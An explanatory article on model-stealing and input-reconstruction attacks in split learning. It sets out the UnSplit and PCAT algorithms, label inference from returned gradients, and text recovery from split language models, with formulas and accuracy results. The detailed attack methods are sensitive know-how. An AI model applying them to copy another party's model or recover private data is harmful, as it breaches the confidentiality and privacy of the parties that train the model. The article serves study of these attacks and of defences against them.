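# Stealing a model in split learning: how much knowing its architecture helps the attacker

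## Split learning and what an attacker may know of a model

Split learning trains a single neural network in parts that different parties hold. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) introduced the method. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Usually, a client with sensitive data computes the first few layers and a server with more computing power computes the rest, so the raw data stay with the client. Hospitals are a common example of a client, because privacy law often bars them from pooling patient records. The network's architecture is the types, number, sizes and connections of its layers, and its parameters are the numerical values (weights and biases) that training sets.

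Besides hiding data, the division prevents the client and the server from seeing each other's layers. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks, count keeping each party's model confidential among the main aims of split learning. In model stealing, one party uses whatever passes between the two during training to build a substitute model, its own copy of the part it cannot see.

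### One training step

The client's part is the client model, f, and the server's part is the server model, g. Training runs through the data in small batches, and for each batch the parties do the following.

1. The client runs its examples X through the client model and obtains the intermediate outputs Z = f(X), which papers often call "smashed data". It sends Z to the server together with the labels Y, the correct answers.
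2. The server runs Z through the server model and compares the predictions g(Z) with Y by means of a loss function ℓ, a number that grows as the predictions get worse.
3. The server works backwards through its layers and computes the gradient of the loss, the rate at which ℓ changes with each parameter. It adjusts its parameters to lower the loss.
4. The server sends the client ∂ℓ/∂Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the intermediate outputs, and the client adjusts its own parameters.

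The chain rule lets the client carry out the last step without seeing the server model. For the client's parameters θ, the gradient is the product ∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂Z · ∂Z/∂θ. The server supplies the first factor, and the client computes the second from its own layers. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) writes out the same derivation layer by layer. Neither message includes a description of an architecture. The server has to know how many numbers Z holds for each example, but the exchange doesn't require the client to disclose which layers produced them.

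In this two-part form, the server receives every label. When the labels are secret, such as a patient's disease status, the parties can use a U-shaped variant, which *Split learning for health* (2018) recommends for such cases. The client keeps the first layers, f, and the last layers, h, while the server holds the middle layers, g. The client sends Z without labels, the server returns g(Z), and the client computes the predictions h(g(Z)) and the loss. Gradients then travel the same path in reverse. *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) illustrates the layout with three hospitals that train one model while each keeps its own records. To steal the complete network, the server must now copy two hidden parts, f and h, without ever receiving the training labels.

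### Many clients

When several clients take part in plain split learning, they train one at a time while the others wait. Before its turn, a client loads the weights of the client that trained last, either through a central server or directly from that client (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022, *UnSplit*).

Federated learning, the better-known method of training on scattered data, lets clients train at the same time instead of taking turns. Each client receives the whole network, trains it on local data and sends back an update. A server averages the updates and sends the result back for the next round. Every participant therefore holds the complete model. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that a free-rider can join without contributing any data and download the latest version, so it has no need to steal the model.

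Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, combined the two methods into split federated learning. All clients run their client models in parallel and send intermediate outputs to a main server, which completes the forward pass and returns gradients. A separate machine, the fed server, averages the client models and sends the average back to all clients. The main server may either train a separate copy of the server model for each client and average the copies, or keep a single server model and update it on each client's intermediate outputs in turn, in random order.

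Whether the main server needs an attack to get the client model depends on who does the averaging. Thapa and colleagues deliberately keep the client models away from the main server by having a separate fed server average them. *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency* (2025) describes a workflow in which clients upload their models to the same server that trains the server model. That server already has the clients' parameters, so it doesn't need an attack. Even with a separate fed server, all clients hold the same client model after each round, so a single client colluding with the main server could give it the entire client model.

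### Why either party would want a copy

After training, neither party can run the service alone. The server cannot turn a raw image into the intermediate outputs that its layers expect, and the client of a two-part network cannot turn those outputs into a prediction. In *PCAT*, Gao and Zhang (2023) consider a compute provider and a data provider that train a model together for profit. A server that copies the client model can make predictions without the client and keep all the revenue. The client likewise has a motive to copy the server model, because it would then own the full network and could use it without paying or asking anyone.

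In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cite a Google model with 340 million parameters that needed hardware costing 61,000 dollars for each training run. They add that the search for a good architecture and training procedure often costs more than the final training. An architecture therefore has commercial value of its own. They also distinguish theft from reconnaissance, in which the attacker wants a copy of the model to prepare attacks on the original. The attacker can use the copy to craft adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misjudges them) and then use them against the original.

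Thapa and colleagues thought the client model fairly safe. They considered it highly unlikely that a curious main server could work out all of the client's weights if the client's fully connected layers are wide enough, but they acknowledged a higher risk for small client models. Their reasoning assumes that an attacker needs the weights themselves.

### What counts as a successful copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals, and for most thieves the easiest of them is enough.

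An attacker seeking task accuracy tries to maximise the probability that the copy, Ô, labels an input correctly, so that Ô(x) = y for an input x with true label y. Fidelity measures how often the copy agrees with the victim, O, including where the victim errs, so the attacker maximises the probability that Ô(x) = O(x) over inputs of some chosen kind. The two goals differ whenever the victim is imperfect. If the victim is right on 90% of test images, a copy that labels every image correctly has a fidelity of only 90%, because it disagrees with the victim on the other 10%. Functional equivalence is the strictest goal and requires that Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

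Even functionally equivalent models can have different parameters. In a network that uses ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's outputs. You can also reorder the neurons within a layer. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which of many equivalent sets of weights the victim has.

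How much it helps to know a model's architecture depends largely on the attacker's goal. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on model stealing, describes the theft of learned parameters as an attack on a model whose architecture the attacker already knows. Attackers who want to match the victim's effectiveness have used the same architecture, a different one of the same type, or a different class of model. When the goal is fidelity, the importance of knowing the architecture seems to fall between these two cases. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that attackers who train a substitute do not always need the architecture, but cites earlier work in which knowing it raised fidelity.

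Most model-stealing attacks in split learning aim to match the original network's task accuracy, which is called functionality stealing. The hidden part of the network cannot make predictions alone, so researchers connect the attacker's substitute for it to the part the attacker already holds and test the combined network. The accuracy gap is the original network's test accuracy minus the combined network's, in percentage points. If the original network scores 90% and the server scores 86% with its substitute for the client model, the gap is 4 points. A small gap is weak evidence of fidelity, since two networks can reach the same score while making different mistakes.

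### Stealing a model and recovering its inputs

Much of the literature on split learning concerns leaks of the client's private data rather than theft of its model, but the methods overlap. The attack of Erdoğan and colleagues copies the client model and reconstructs the client's images together. The copy is judged by its test accuracy, and the images by the mean squared error between original and recovered pixels.

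Zhu and colleagues also train a substitute for the client model, which they call a simulator. They use it to build a decoder that turns intermediate outputs back into images, and their main results concern recovering private data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report a reconstruction error below 0.025 when the model is cut at what they count as level 7. They also infer over 98% of the hidden labels in the U-shaped variant. These are serious breaches of privacy, but the results don't measure how well the simulator would classify new images if the server used it. Surveys also blur the line between stealing a model and reconstructing data. For example, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) classes functionality stealing as a subtype of data reconstruction.

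In the feature-space hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues, the server recovers the client's data by returning false gradients that steer the client model towards outputs the server can decode. Gao and Zhang observe that this ruins the training task, which leaves no useful client model to steal, and that clients can detect it. Hijacking is an active attack because it interferes with training. A passive attacker, also called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, follows the protocol exactly and works only with what it receives. The client sees the same messages whether or not a passive server is running an attack, so it cannot detect the attack.

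### What the attacker knows beforehand

Each party sees the full architecture and all the parameters of its own part of the model. It may know anything from almost nothing to everything about the other part. Whether it may also query, meaning submit chosen inputs and observe the result, is separate from how much it knows.

| Knowledge of the hidden part | Stricter name | Who is in this position | Right to query |
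|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output format only | Black box | A customer of an online prediction service | Yes, often with fees or daily caps |
| Input and output format only | None that fits: a black box without queries | The server in the harder setting of Zhu and colleagues | No |
| Architecture | Grey box | The server in the attack of Erdoğan and colleagues | No |
| Architecture and loss function | Grey box | The client in the attacks of Li and colleagues | Gradients only |
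| Architecture and starting weights | Grey box | The best-informed attacker in an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues | Yes |
| Architecture and trained parameters | White box | Any client in federated learning | Not needed |

Oliynyk and colleagues call a model a white box if the attacker knows both its architecture and its parameters, a black box if the attacker can obtain only its outputs, and a grey box in every case between. Under this definition, an attacker facing a white box already has the model and doesn't need to steal it. Papers on split learning often use "white-box" more loosely, for an attack that needs the architecture of the hidden part but still has to find its parameters. Under the stricter definition, that is a grey-box attack. The terms "known-architecture attack" and "unknown-architecture attack" avoid this confusion.

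Researchers disagree on whether a server would know the client's architecture. Erdoğan and colleagues consider it realistic, and give the example of a researcher who runs the server, designs the network and recruits healthcare providers as clients. Zhu and colleagues first assume that the parties agree on the whole architecture before training, then test a server that knows only the dimensions of the client model's input and output. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that assuming the server knows the architecture contradicts the basic principle of split learning, under which the client's knowledge stays hidden from the server. Training works whether or not the server knows the client's layers, so the answer depends on who designed the network. A client that picks its own first layers could keep them secret.

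Starting weights are the values that a model's parameters have before training begins. An attacker may know them, because many developers adapt a public pretrained model, and anyone who identifies that model has the starting weights. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much they help on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, by training copies on a victim's answers. Copies that shared the victim's starting weights and the order of its training batches reached a fidelity of 93.7% on test images. Copies that shared neither reached 93.4%, and copies that shared only the starting weights reached 93.1%. The starting weights therefore made almost no difference on ordinary test images. On uniformly random inputs the gap was wider, with 65.7% for copies that shared both and 60.2% for copies that shared neither. These attackers could query a complete model, so the result is only weak evidence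 about split learning.

A split-learning server differs from other model thieves mainly in that it cannot query the model it wants to steal. In standard model stealing, the attacker picks an input x, receives the victim's output, and collects enough such pairs to train a copy. The server receives only the output f(x), for inputs that the client chose and the server never sees, so Gao and Zhang rule out query-based methods for stealing a client model. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that their server has one advantage over an attacker who queries a model as an ordinary customer, because the outputs it receives come from real training data, but they decline to rank the two attackers. The last layers of a U-shaped network are a partial exception, since the server supplies their inputs and gets gradients back, though never predictions. A client that attacks the server model is better placed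 because it chooses what it sends and receives a gradient every time, even if the server withholds its predictions.

A server that cannot query the client model can still search for parameters and inputs that would reproduce the intermediate outputs it received, as the UnSplit attack of Erdoğan and colleagues does. This search requires an architecture for the parameters. The server can also design its own client model and train it against the server model, as in Gao and Zhang's PCAT. This does not require knowing the client's architecture, but it does require auxiliary data, which are examples for the same or a similar task that the server holds independently of the protocol.

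## Attacks demonstrated with the architecture known

In UnSplit, the attack of Erdoğan and colleagues, the server knows the client model's architecture and receives its intermediate outputs, but has no auxiliary data. The search for a copy of the client model doesn't use the labels, the gradients or the server model either, so it runs the same way whether the network ends at the server or back at the client. UnSplit is a good first test of how much knowing the architecture helps, because the attacker has almost nothing else to use.

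### How UnSplit searches for a copy

The server has two unknowns, the client's images and the client's parameters, and it has to guess both.

1. The server builds a copy of the client model with the same architecture and fills it with random parameters. It also makes up some starting images of the right size.
2. It runs the made-up images through the copy and compares the result with the intermediate outputs that the client really sent.
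3. It holds the copy's parameters fixed and adjusts the images, by a series of gradient steps, so that the difference shrinks.
4. It holds the images fixed and adjusts the copy's parameters in the same way.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the difference stops shrinking.

Write f(θ, x) for the intermediate outputs that the client computed from its true images x with its true parameters θ. The copy is f̃, its parameters are θ̃ and the guessed images are x̃. The server then solves these two problems in turn:

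x̃* = argmin over x̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), f(θ, x)) + λ · TV(x̃)

θ̃* = argmin over θ̃ of MSE(f̃(θ̃, x̃), f(θ, x))

"Argmin" is the value that makes the expression smallest, and MSE is the mean squared error. The server can compute either expression without having x or θ, because f(θ, x) is the message it received.

The extra term in the first line, TV, is the total variation of the guessed image, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ:

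TV(x) = Σ √( |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|² + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|² ), summed over all pixel positions i, j

A pixel that differs by 0.3 from one neighbour and by 0.4 from the other adds 0.5 to the sum. Total variation is higher in noisy images than in smooth ones, so the term steers the search towards images that look like photographs or drawings. Erdoğan and colleagues set the term's weight, λ, to 0.1 when the client held up to three layers and to 1 when it held more, so the attack relied more on smoothness at the deeper cuts.

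The attack alternates between estimating the images and estimating the parameters because changing both in the same gradient step often gave poor results. Each task is more familiar on its own: with the parameters fixed, the server is inverting a model it can run itself, as in a 2019 attack by He, Zhang and Lee, and with the images fixed, it is training a network on pairs of inputs and outputs. An attacker can choose how many steps to take on each task, and could divide the unknowns further, for instance layer by layer.

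### How well the copies performed

Erdoğan and colleagues tested the attack on three ten-class datasets: MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks have several convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They trained each network on the full training set, attacked it at six split depths and averaged the results over five random sets of ten images. They left out deeper splits because a client that computes most of the network gains little from split learning. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, with the copied client model.

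| Layers held by the client | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45 | 86.1 | 58.03 |
| 2 | 95.69 | 84.34 | 54.02 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 81.24 | 55.15 |
| 4 | 76.27 | 66.17 | 43.69 |
| 5 | 65.27 | 11.54 | 46.75 |
| 6 | 63.3 | 16.12 | 18.54 |

The original network scored about 98% on MNIST, and the copy scores lower by roughly half a point at depth 1, 4 points at depth 3 and 35 points at depth 6. On CIFAR-10, where the original scored about 71%, the gap is 13 points at depth 1 and 52 points at depth 6. The Fashion-MNIST copy does little better than random guessing from depth 5 onwards. Random guessing would score 10% on any of the three datasets.

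These results support the claim that a server can steal a functionally similar client model knowing just its architecture, but only when the client model is shallow and the images are easy. Gao and Zhang write that the performance of earlier attacks deteriorates dramatically once the client has two or more layers. But UnSplit's own MNIST results decline more gradually, losing less than 4 points between depth 1 and depth 3 before falling sharply at depth 4.

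The quality of the recovered images poorly predicts the quality of the copied model. On Fashion-MNIST, moving the cut from depth 2 to depth 5 slightly reduced the mean squared error between the recovered and original images, from 0.197 to 0.167, but the copy's accuracy fell from 84% to 12%. On CIFAR-10, moving the cut from depth 5 to depth 6 reduced the image error from 0.111 to 0.089, while the copy's accuracy fell from 47% to 19%.

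The attack also recovered images more accurately after the client model had been trained. On Fashion-MNIST, the image error averaged over the six depths was 0.189 when the client model still had its random starting parameters and 0.149 after training. Erdoğan and colleagues explain that the outputs of a trained model preserve more information about its inputs. But they warn against treating an untrained client as safe, because the images they recovered from one were still often recognisable.

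UnSplit took one to five minutes to recover one image on a personal computer. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey from 2024, lists the time this iterative process takes as one of UnSplit's two limitations. The other is its assumption that the server knows the architecture. At one minute per image, a single computer would need about six weeks to recover the 60,000 training images of MNIST, but an attacker who wants only the client model can stop much earlier.

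In another attack by He, Zhang and Lee, the attacker submits its own images to the client model and trains a second network to turn the outputs back into images. Erdoğan and colleagues counted how many queries this attack needed to match UnSplit's image quality. At depth 1 it took 12 queries on MNIST, 17 on Fashion-MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10, and at depth 4 it took between 70 and 76. If a split-learning server could send such queries, a few dozen would help it roughly as much as knowing the architecture, at least for recovering images.

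### Why a perfect match can still be the wrong model

A copy can reproduce every intermediate output exactly and still fail on new images. Erdoğan and colleagues report the decline with depth but do not derive it from this problem. The explanation that follows is based on elementary algebra, not on their experiments.

If a client model has a single weight of 2 and an image has a single pixel of 0.3, the client sends 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the server. The server might guess a weight of 3 and a pixel of 0.2, which also give 0.6. This guess has zero error, so the search stops. If the next image has a pixel of 0.5, the client model gives 1.0 and the server's copy gives 1.5. The server model learned from outputs at the client's scale, so its predictions from the copy's outputs may be wrong.

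The same thing happens with many weights and pixels. A linear layer multiplies the pixels x by a table of weights W. For every invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect a second matrix A⁻¹ undoes,

Wx = (WA)(A⁻¹x).

A copy with the weights WA therefore matches the client perfectly if the server also guesses the images A⁻¹x. In the example above, W is 2 and A is 1.5. The same A works for every image, so the server cannot rule out the wrong answer by collecting more intermediate outputs. For MNIST images, which have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, A has 784² = 614,656 entries. If the client's first layer is fully connected, the server can give these entries almost any values and still match every intermediate output it has seen.

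Replacing W with WA changes the copy's output for every real image, whereas reordering the neurons within a layer leaves the outputs unchanged.

Knowing that the layer is convolutional rules out most choices of A. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. Its matrix W is therefore mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated along its rows. The copy is also convolutional, so WA must have this structure too, and very few matrices A preserve it. Suppose the server's guessed images are sharpened versions of the true ones, so that A is a 3 × 3 blur. To match the client's outputs, the copy would have to combine the client's 3 × 3 kernel with the blur, which generally requires a 5 × 5 kernel, but the copy is restricted to 3 × 3 kernels.

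The number of kernels also matters. If a layer had only one kernel, the server could often pick a wrong kernel and find a strange image that compensates for it. A layer usually applies many kernels to the same image, so the guessed image has to fit all of them. For a greyscale image, the main freedom left in a typical layer of this kind is the overall scale, as in the one-pixel example. For a colour image, the server can mix the red, green and blue values of each pixel by any invertible 3 × 3 matrix and undo the mixing in the kernels, which gives it nine free numbers instead of one. This may partly explain why UnSplit did worse on CIFAR-10 than on the greyscale sets even at depth 1, although CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify.

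Assumptions about images narrow the choice further. Most matrices A turn a photograph into something like static, which has a high total variation (TV), so the TV term penalises them. But the term cannot fix the scale. Dividing every pixel by 1.5 also divides the total variation by 1.5, so the term slightly favours faint images paired with large weights. A server could correct for this by using the fact that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and most images use the whole range, but neither of UnSplit's two objectives includes such a condition.

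Deeper client models bring back some of the lost freedom. ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block, turn many different inputs into the same output. Each further layer also adds parameters the server has to guess, and a fully connected layer adds a great many. Both effects are consistent with the fall in accuracy from depth 4 onwards and with the finding that image quality and copy quality can move in opposite directions, but the experiments were not designed to separate these causes.

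On this account, knowing the architecture helps the server rule out copies that match the outputs in the wrong way, but not identify which of the remaining copies is right. Information that ties the guesses to real images or real parameters would help identify the right one, and some of it might replace knowledge of the architecture.

### Inferring secret labels from gradients

Erdoğan and colleagues' second attack applies when the client keeps the labels and computes the last part of the network. They assume that this part is a single layer and that training uses one example at a time. The server sends the numbers a to the client's layer h and receives gradients back.

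1. The server builds a copy h̃ of the client's layer with random parameters.
2. For each possible label y, it computes the gradient that the copy would produce if y were correct.
3. It picks the label whose gradient lies closest to the one it received.

As a formula, with φ for the parameters of the client's layer and y₀ for the secret label:

ỹ = argmin over y of MSE( ∂ℓ(h(a), y₀)/∂φ, ∂ℓ(h̃(a), y)/∂φ̃ )

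In tests by Erdoğan and colleagues, the server recovered every label. It can then train its own last layer on those labels, and they report that this layer performs as well as the client's.

In the usual kind of classifier, a copy with random parameters is good enough because only the correct class can have a negative entry in the gradient with respect to the layer's biases, whatever the weights are. That gradient is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are three classes, the client's layer predicts (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and the second class is correct. The gradient is then (0.3, −0.7, 0.4). A random copy that predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would produce (0.4, −0.7, 0.3) for the second class. The squared differences between the two gradients add up to 0.02, compared with 1.82 for the first class and 2.22 for the third, so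 the server picks the second class even though its copy is untrained.

This also explains why the attack is limited to one layer. With more layers, the gradients of the earlier layers depend on the hidden weights of the later ones, and a random copy no longer approximates those gradients well.

The formula compares gradients with respect to the parameters of the client's own layer, but in a U-shaped network the client only has to return the gradient with respect to the numbers it received. For a layer with weights V, that gradient is Vᵀ(p − y). It mixes the entries of p − y according to weights that the server doesn't know, so a copy of the layer with random weights helps little. The perfect score therefore seems to apply to a server that receives more than the protocol requires the client to send.

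The returned gradients may still reveal the labels in another way. Examples with the same label tend to produce similar gradients, so the server can group them. *LightSplit*, a May 2026 paper on defences, notes that clustering by similarity can infer labels at the cut. Erdoğan and colleagues mention a clustering attack in which the attacker also has one labelled example of each class, which is enough to match each group to its label.

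The label attack needs the architecture because the server has to compute gradients for a layer of the same shape as the client's. The server needs little extra information to work out that shape. It already knows how many numbers it sends, and the threat model gives it the number of classes, so it can determine the layer's size once it knows that the client has a single fully connected layer. After the server has the labels, it no longer needs the client's architecture, because it can train any suitable last layer in the ordinary way.

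### Later attacks add data or pretrained weights

UnSplit is still the standard example of an attack that uses the architecture and no auxiliary data, and *LightSplit* describes it that way. In other known-architecture attacks, the server usually has more than the architecture. For example, Zhu and colleagues start their simulator from the client's architecture but train it on auxiliary data.

*Guarding the Middle* (2026), a paper on protecting intermediate outputs, likewise assumes a server that knows the client's architecture and holds data similar to the client's. The server trains an inversion network, which turns intermediate outputs back into inputs. To get training examples, it must run its own data through the client model. The paper's objective uses the client's actual parameters for this step, so the server would need those parameters, or a good copy of them, as well as the architecture.

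Attacks on language models often assume the server knows the starting weights as well as the architecture, because many clients fine-tune a public pretrained model, or continue training it, on their own text. The server then lacks only the changes made by fine-tuning. *Gradient Mirage* (2026) calls this "semi-white-box" access and describes it as realistic and widely adopted in research on split language models.

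Yao and Li, in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, adapted UnSplit to this situation. Their server starts its copy from the public weights instead of random ones. It cannot adjust tokens (words or pieces of words) by small gradient steps as it can pixels, so it searches for the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token, then picks the token whose list is nearest. The attack still alternates between updating the guessed inputs and the guessed parameters.

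The client held the layers that turn tokens into numbers and the first transformer layer. In the first training step, while the client's weights were still the public ones, the server recovered 82.57% of the tokens for GPT-2, a small language model. In the second step, after a single update, it recovered 0.415%. Recovery also fell for the larger models tested, from 43.55% to 2.95% for OPT and from 19.82% to 0.12% for Llama 3.

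The architecture was the same in both steps, so knowing it was not enough. Yet one update changes the weights very little, and Yao and Li call the collapse in recovery surprising. They trace much of it to dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. The server may know where the dropout layers are and how often they act, but it doesn't know which numbers they removed, so even a perfect copy would not reproduce the outputs it is trying to match. When Yao and Li switched dropout off, recovery in the second step rose above 80% for GPT-2 and above 50% for OPT.

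They also blame layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard mean and spread. They say the client's layers store averages from private text that the server's copy lacks. The attack did work in the second step, once the copy had processed the same private text. But standard layer normalisation computes the mean and spread afresh for each input and stores neither.

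The number of unknown parameters also mattered. Yao and Li repeated the test with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. This cut the client's trainable parameters for GPT-2 from 46.5 million to about 25,000, and recovery in the second step rose from 0.415% to 11.69%. Adding layers to the client made recovery harder. With four GPT-2 layers on the client, the attack failed even in the first step, when the server's copy started from exactly the right weights.

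Yao and Li conclude that split learning can preserve privacy when clients fine-tune large language models. That conclusion depends partly on their decision to exclude inversion networks, on the ground that a server would not have text similar to the client's private data. In *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe BiSR, an attack that uses an inversion network. BiSR relies on the assumption that fine-tuning leaves the client's weights close to the public ones, so the server can train the network with the public weights. It then combines the network's result with information from the gradients, and according to the survey this recovers text significantly more accurately than either source alone. If the assumption holds, the failure of an adapted UnSplit is little evidence that the client's text is safe.

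*What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) assumes that its passive attacker already has a copy of the client's GPT-2 layers. The attacker uses either the public version of those layers or a copy taken from the client's model after training to recover 32-token passages. The architecture is the same in both cases, and only the parameters differ.

All these language-model attacks try to recover the client's text, and Yao and Li score the tokens and phrases that the server recovers. A server with the public weights already has a working version of the client's layers and could connect it to its own fine-tuned part without any search. The scores don't measure how much accuracy the combined model would lose on the client's task.

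## Attacks demonstrated with the architecture unknown

In PCAT, Gao and Zhang's attack, the server makes up for not knowing the client's architecture by using auxiliary data, a few labelled examples of the client's task. It therefore has real images of its own, whereas UnSplit's server has to guess the client's images. PCAT's server can also steal the model without reproducing the client's intermediate outputs.

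The server still has to know the task, the input format and how many numbers the client sends for each example, so that the substitute it designs fits onto the server model. Gao and Zhang also assume that both parties use the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), which they describe as the default in split learning.

### How PCAT trains a substitute

The simplest version begins once training is over. The server keeps its trained model g fixed, gives its substitute f̃ random parameters θ̃, and adjusts them to reduce the loss on its own images X′ with labels Y′:

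θ̃* = argmin over θ̃ of ℓ(g(f̃(θ̃, X′)), Y′)

This is ordinary classifier training, except that only the first layers are updated. Gao and Zhang call this version Vanilla-PCAT. In the full attack, the server trains the substitute alongside the real client model, and the two parties do the following for each batch:

1. The client sends its intermediate outputs Z and the labels Y, as usual.
2. The server picks examples with the same labels from its own data and runs them through the substitute.
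3. It runs the client's outputs and the substitute's outputs through the server model separately and computes a loss for each.
4. It uses the client's loss to update the server model and to compute the gradient that it returns to the client.
5. It uses the other loss to update the substitute, and nothing else.

The server in effect runs a second client, the substitute, on its own images. The substitute's gradient is ∂ℓ/∂Z̃ · ∂Z̃/∂θ̃, where Z̃ = f̃(X′). The real client's gradient has the same two factors, but the server can compute both only for the substitute.

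Zhu and colleagues, who start from nearly the same method, give two reasons for keeping the server model fixed in the last step. First, the protocol allows the server to train its model only on the client's data, and a passive attacker follows the protocol. Second, a fixed server model forces the substitute to produce outputs that suit it, whereas if both could change, the server model might adapt to a poor substitute.

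PCAT is a passive attack, so it leaves the client nothing to detect. It also needs little computing power. In Zhu and colleagues' test on half of a data-centre graphics processor, a training step and the attack together took about 0.12 seconds. The server can use the same method unchanged on several clients that take turns and pass on their weights, because they are training a single client model.

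### How accurate the copies were

Gao and Zhang tested PCAT on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They cut each network at what they call layer 2. They count each block of layers as one layer, so the client held four convolutional layers of VGG16, the network they used for CIFAR-10.

The first accuracy row in the table below is the baseline. It shows the accuracy a server gets by ignoring the client and training a complete network on its own examples. An attack is useful only if it beats this baseline.

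| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | MobileNet |
| Client's training images | 54,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Server's images per class | 5 | 250 | 10 |
| Server's images in total | 50 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy, server training alone (%) | 63.38 | 74.16 | 13.62 |
| Accuracy, attack after training (%) | 91.67 | 85.62 | 69.8 |
| Accuracy, attack during training (%) | 96.89 | 89.48 | 73.46 |
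| Accuracy, original network (%) | 99 | 93.2 | about 80 |

The full attack leaves an accuracy gap of about 2 points on MNIST, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on Tiny ImageNet. Most of the improvement over training alone comes from attaching the substitute to the trained server model, which the simple version already does. Attacking during training adds another 4 to 5 points.

The benefit is largest on Tiny ImageNet. A server with ten images per class can hardly train a 200-class network alone, but with the server model's help it comes close to the original's accuracy. With that help and only one image per class, it reached 45.4% accuracy, more than three times what it achieved alone with ten images per class.

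PCAT needs labelled data in place of knowledge of the architecture, and how much it needs depends on the task. On MNIST, one example of each digit gave 90.77% and 25 of each gave 97.91%. On CIFAR-10, ten images per class gave only 49.03%. PCAT did much better with 2,500 images, but with that many the server could train a fairly good network without any attack, so PCAT added only 15 points.

The server can use any architecture for the substitute that takes the right inputs and produces outputs of the right size. Gao and Zhang tried architectures simpler and more complex than the client's. The client's own architecture worked best, slightly better than a more complex one.

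### Why the server model gives so much away

The server has no access to the client's images, but its model was trained on the intermediate outputs from all of them, tens of thousands of examples. Its parameters therefore contain much of the information the network uses to tell the classes apart. The substitute only has to learn to turn an image into a form that the server model can use. For each of the server's own images, the gradient passed back through the server model indicates how the substitute's output should change.

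This also explains why the substitute can have a different architecture. Suppose the server model receives two numbers and predicts "cat" whenever the first is larger. The client model turns a photograph of a cat into (5, 1). A substitute that turns the same photograph into (3, 2) gets the same prediction, although its output is different. Functionality stealing only requires the substitute to produce outputs that the server model classifies correctly.

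Because the server in PCAT has real images and their labels, it also avoids UnSplit's problem of pairing the wrong weights with the wrong images. A substitute that works at the wrong scale tends to predict the wrong labels, and training corrects it.

Gao and Zhang's experiments with missing classes are the best evidence that the knowledge lies in the server model. The server had no examples of the digit 3 in one experiment and no photographs of deer in another. A server that trained alone never recognised the missing class. The table shows how often the other networks recognised it.

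| Accuracy on the class missing from the server's data (%) | Digit 3 (MNIST) | Deer (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Server training alone | 0 | 0 |
| Attack after training | 78.91 | 51.5 |
| Attack during training | 94.95 | 70.2 |
| Original network | 99.11 | 95.2 |

The substitute was never trained on a 3, so the ability to recognise one must have come from the server model. Gao and Zhang suggest that a subset of the classes is enough to learn how the client model maps images to outputs. The curves of a 3, for example, also occur in 2s and 8s, so a substitute that handles those curves correctly produces outputs that the server model can classify as a 3. The explanation works less well for deer, where the attack still lost 25 points.

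When Gao and Zhang removed more classes, accuracy on all of MNIST stayed above 90% with four digits missing. On CIFAR-10, the full attack did as well with examples of only three classes as the simple version did with nine.

Zhu and colleagues argue that if the server model is the source of the leak, a deeper cut should reduce what the server learns, because the server holds less of the network. In their 20-layer network, ResNet-20, the server holds eleven layers and about 245,000 parameters at the shallowest cut, but five layers and about 149,000 parameters at the deeper level 7 cut.

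### Why attacking during training works better

Gao and Zhang first noticed the advantage of attacking during training when they were stealing complete models. Their attacker had 100 images of digits and could see the probabilities predicted by a victim model that scored 98.82%. A copy trained on the images alone scored 73.52%. Training it to imitate the finished victim raised this to 82.06%, and training it to imitate the victim at every stage of the victim's training raised it to 88.44%.

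A split-learning server can do something similar because it has every intermediate version of the server model. With a single example of each digit, the server scored 51.33% alone, 83.05% with the simple version of PCAT and 90.7% with the full attack. Training the substitute alongside the client model also brought its outputs closer to the client's.

According to Gao and Zhang, the changing server model gives the substitute a series of targets that leads it to the final one. Another possible reason is that the server has few examples. With a fixed server model and ten images, a substitute with enough parameters soon reaches a loss close to zero and then learns almost nothing more. A server model that keeps changing produces new errors on the same ten images, so the substitute has to keep improving. This would fit Gao and Zhang's observation that the simple version converges faster but to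 a lower accuracy. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

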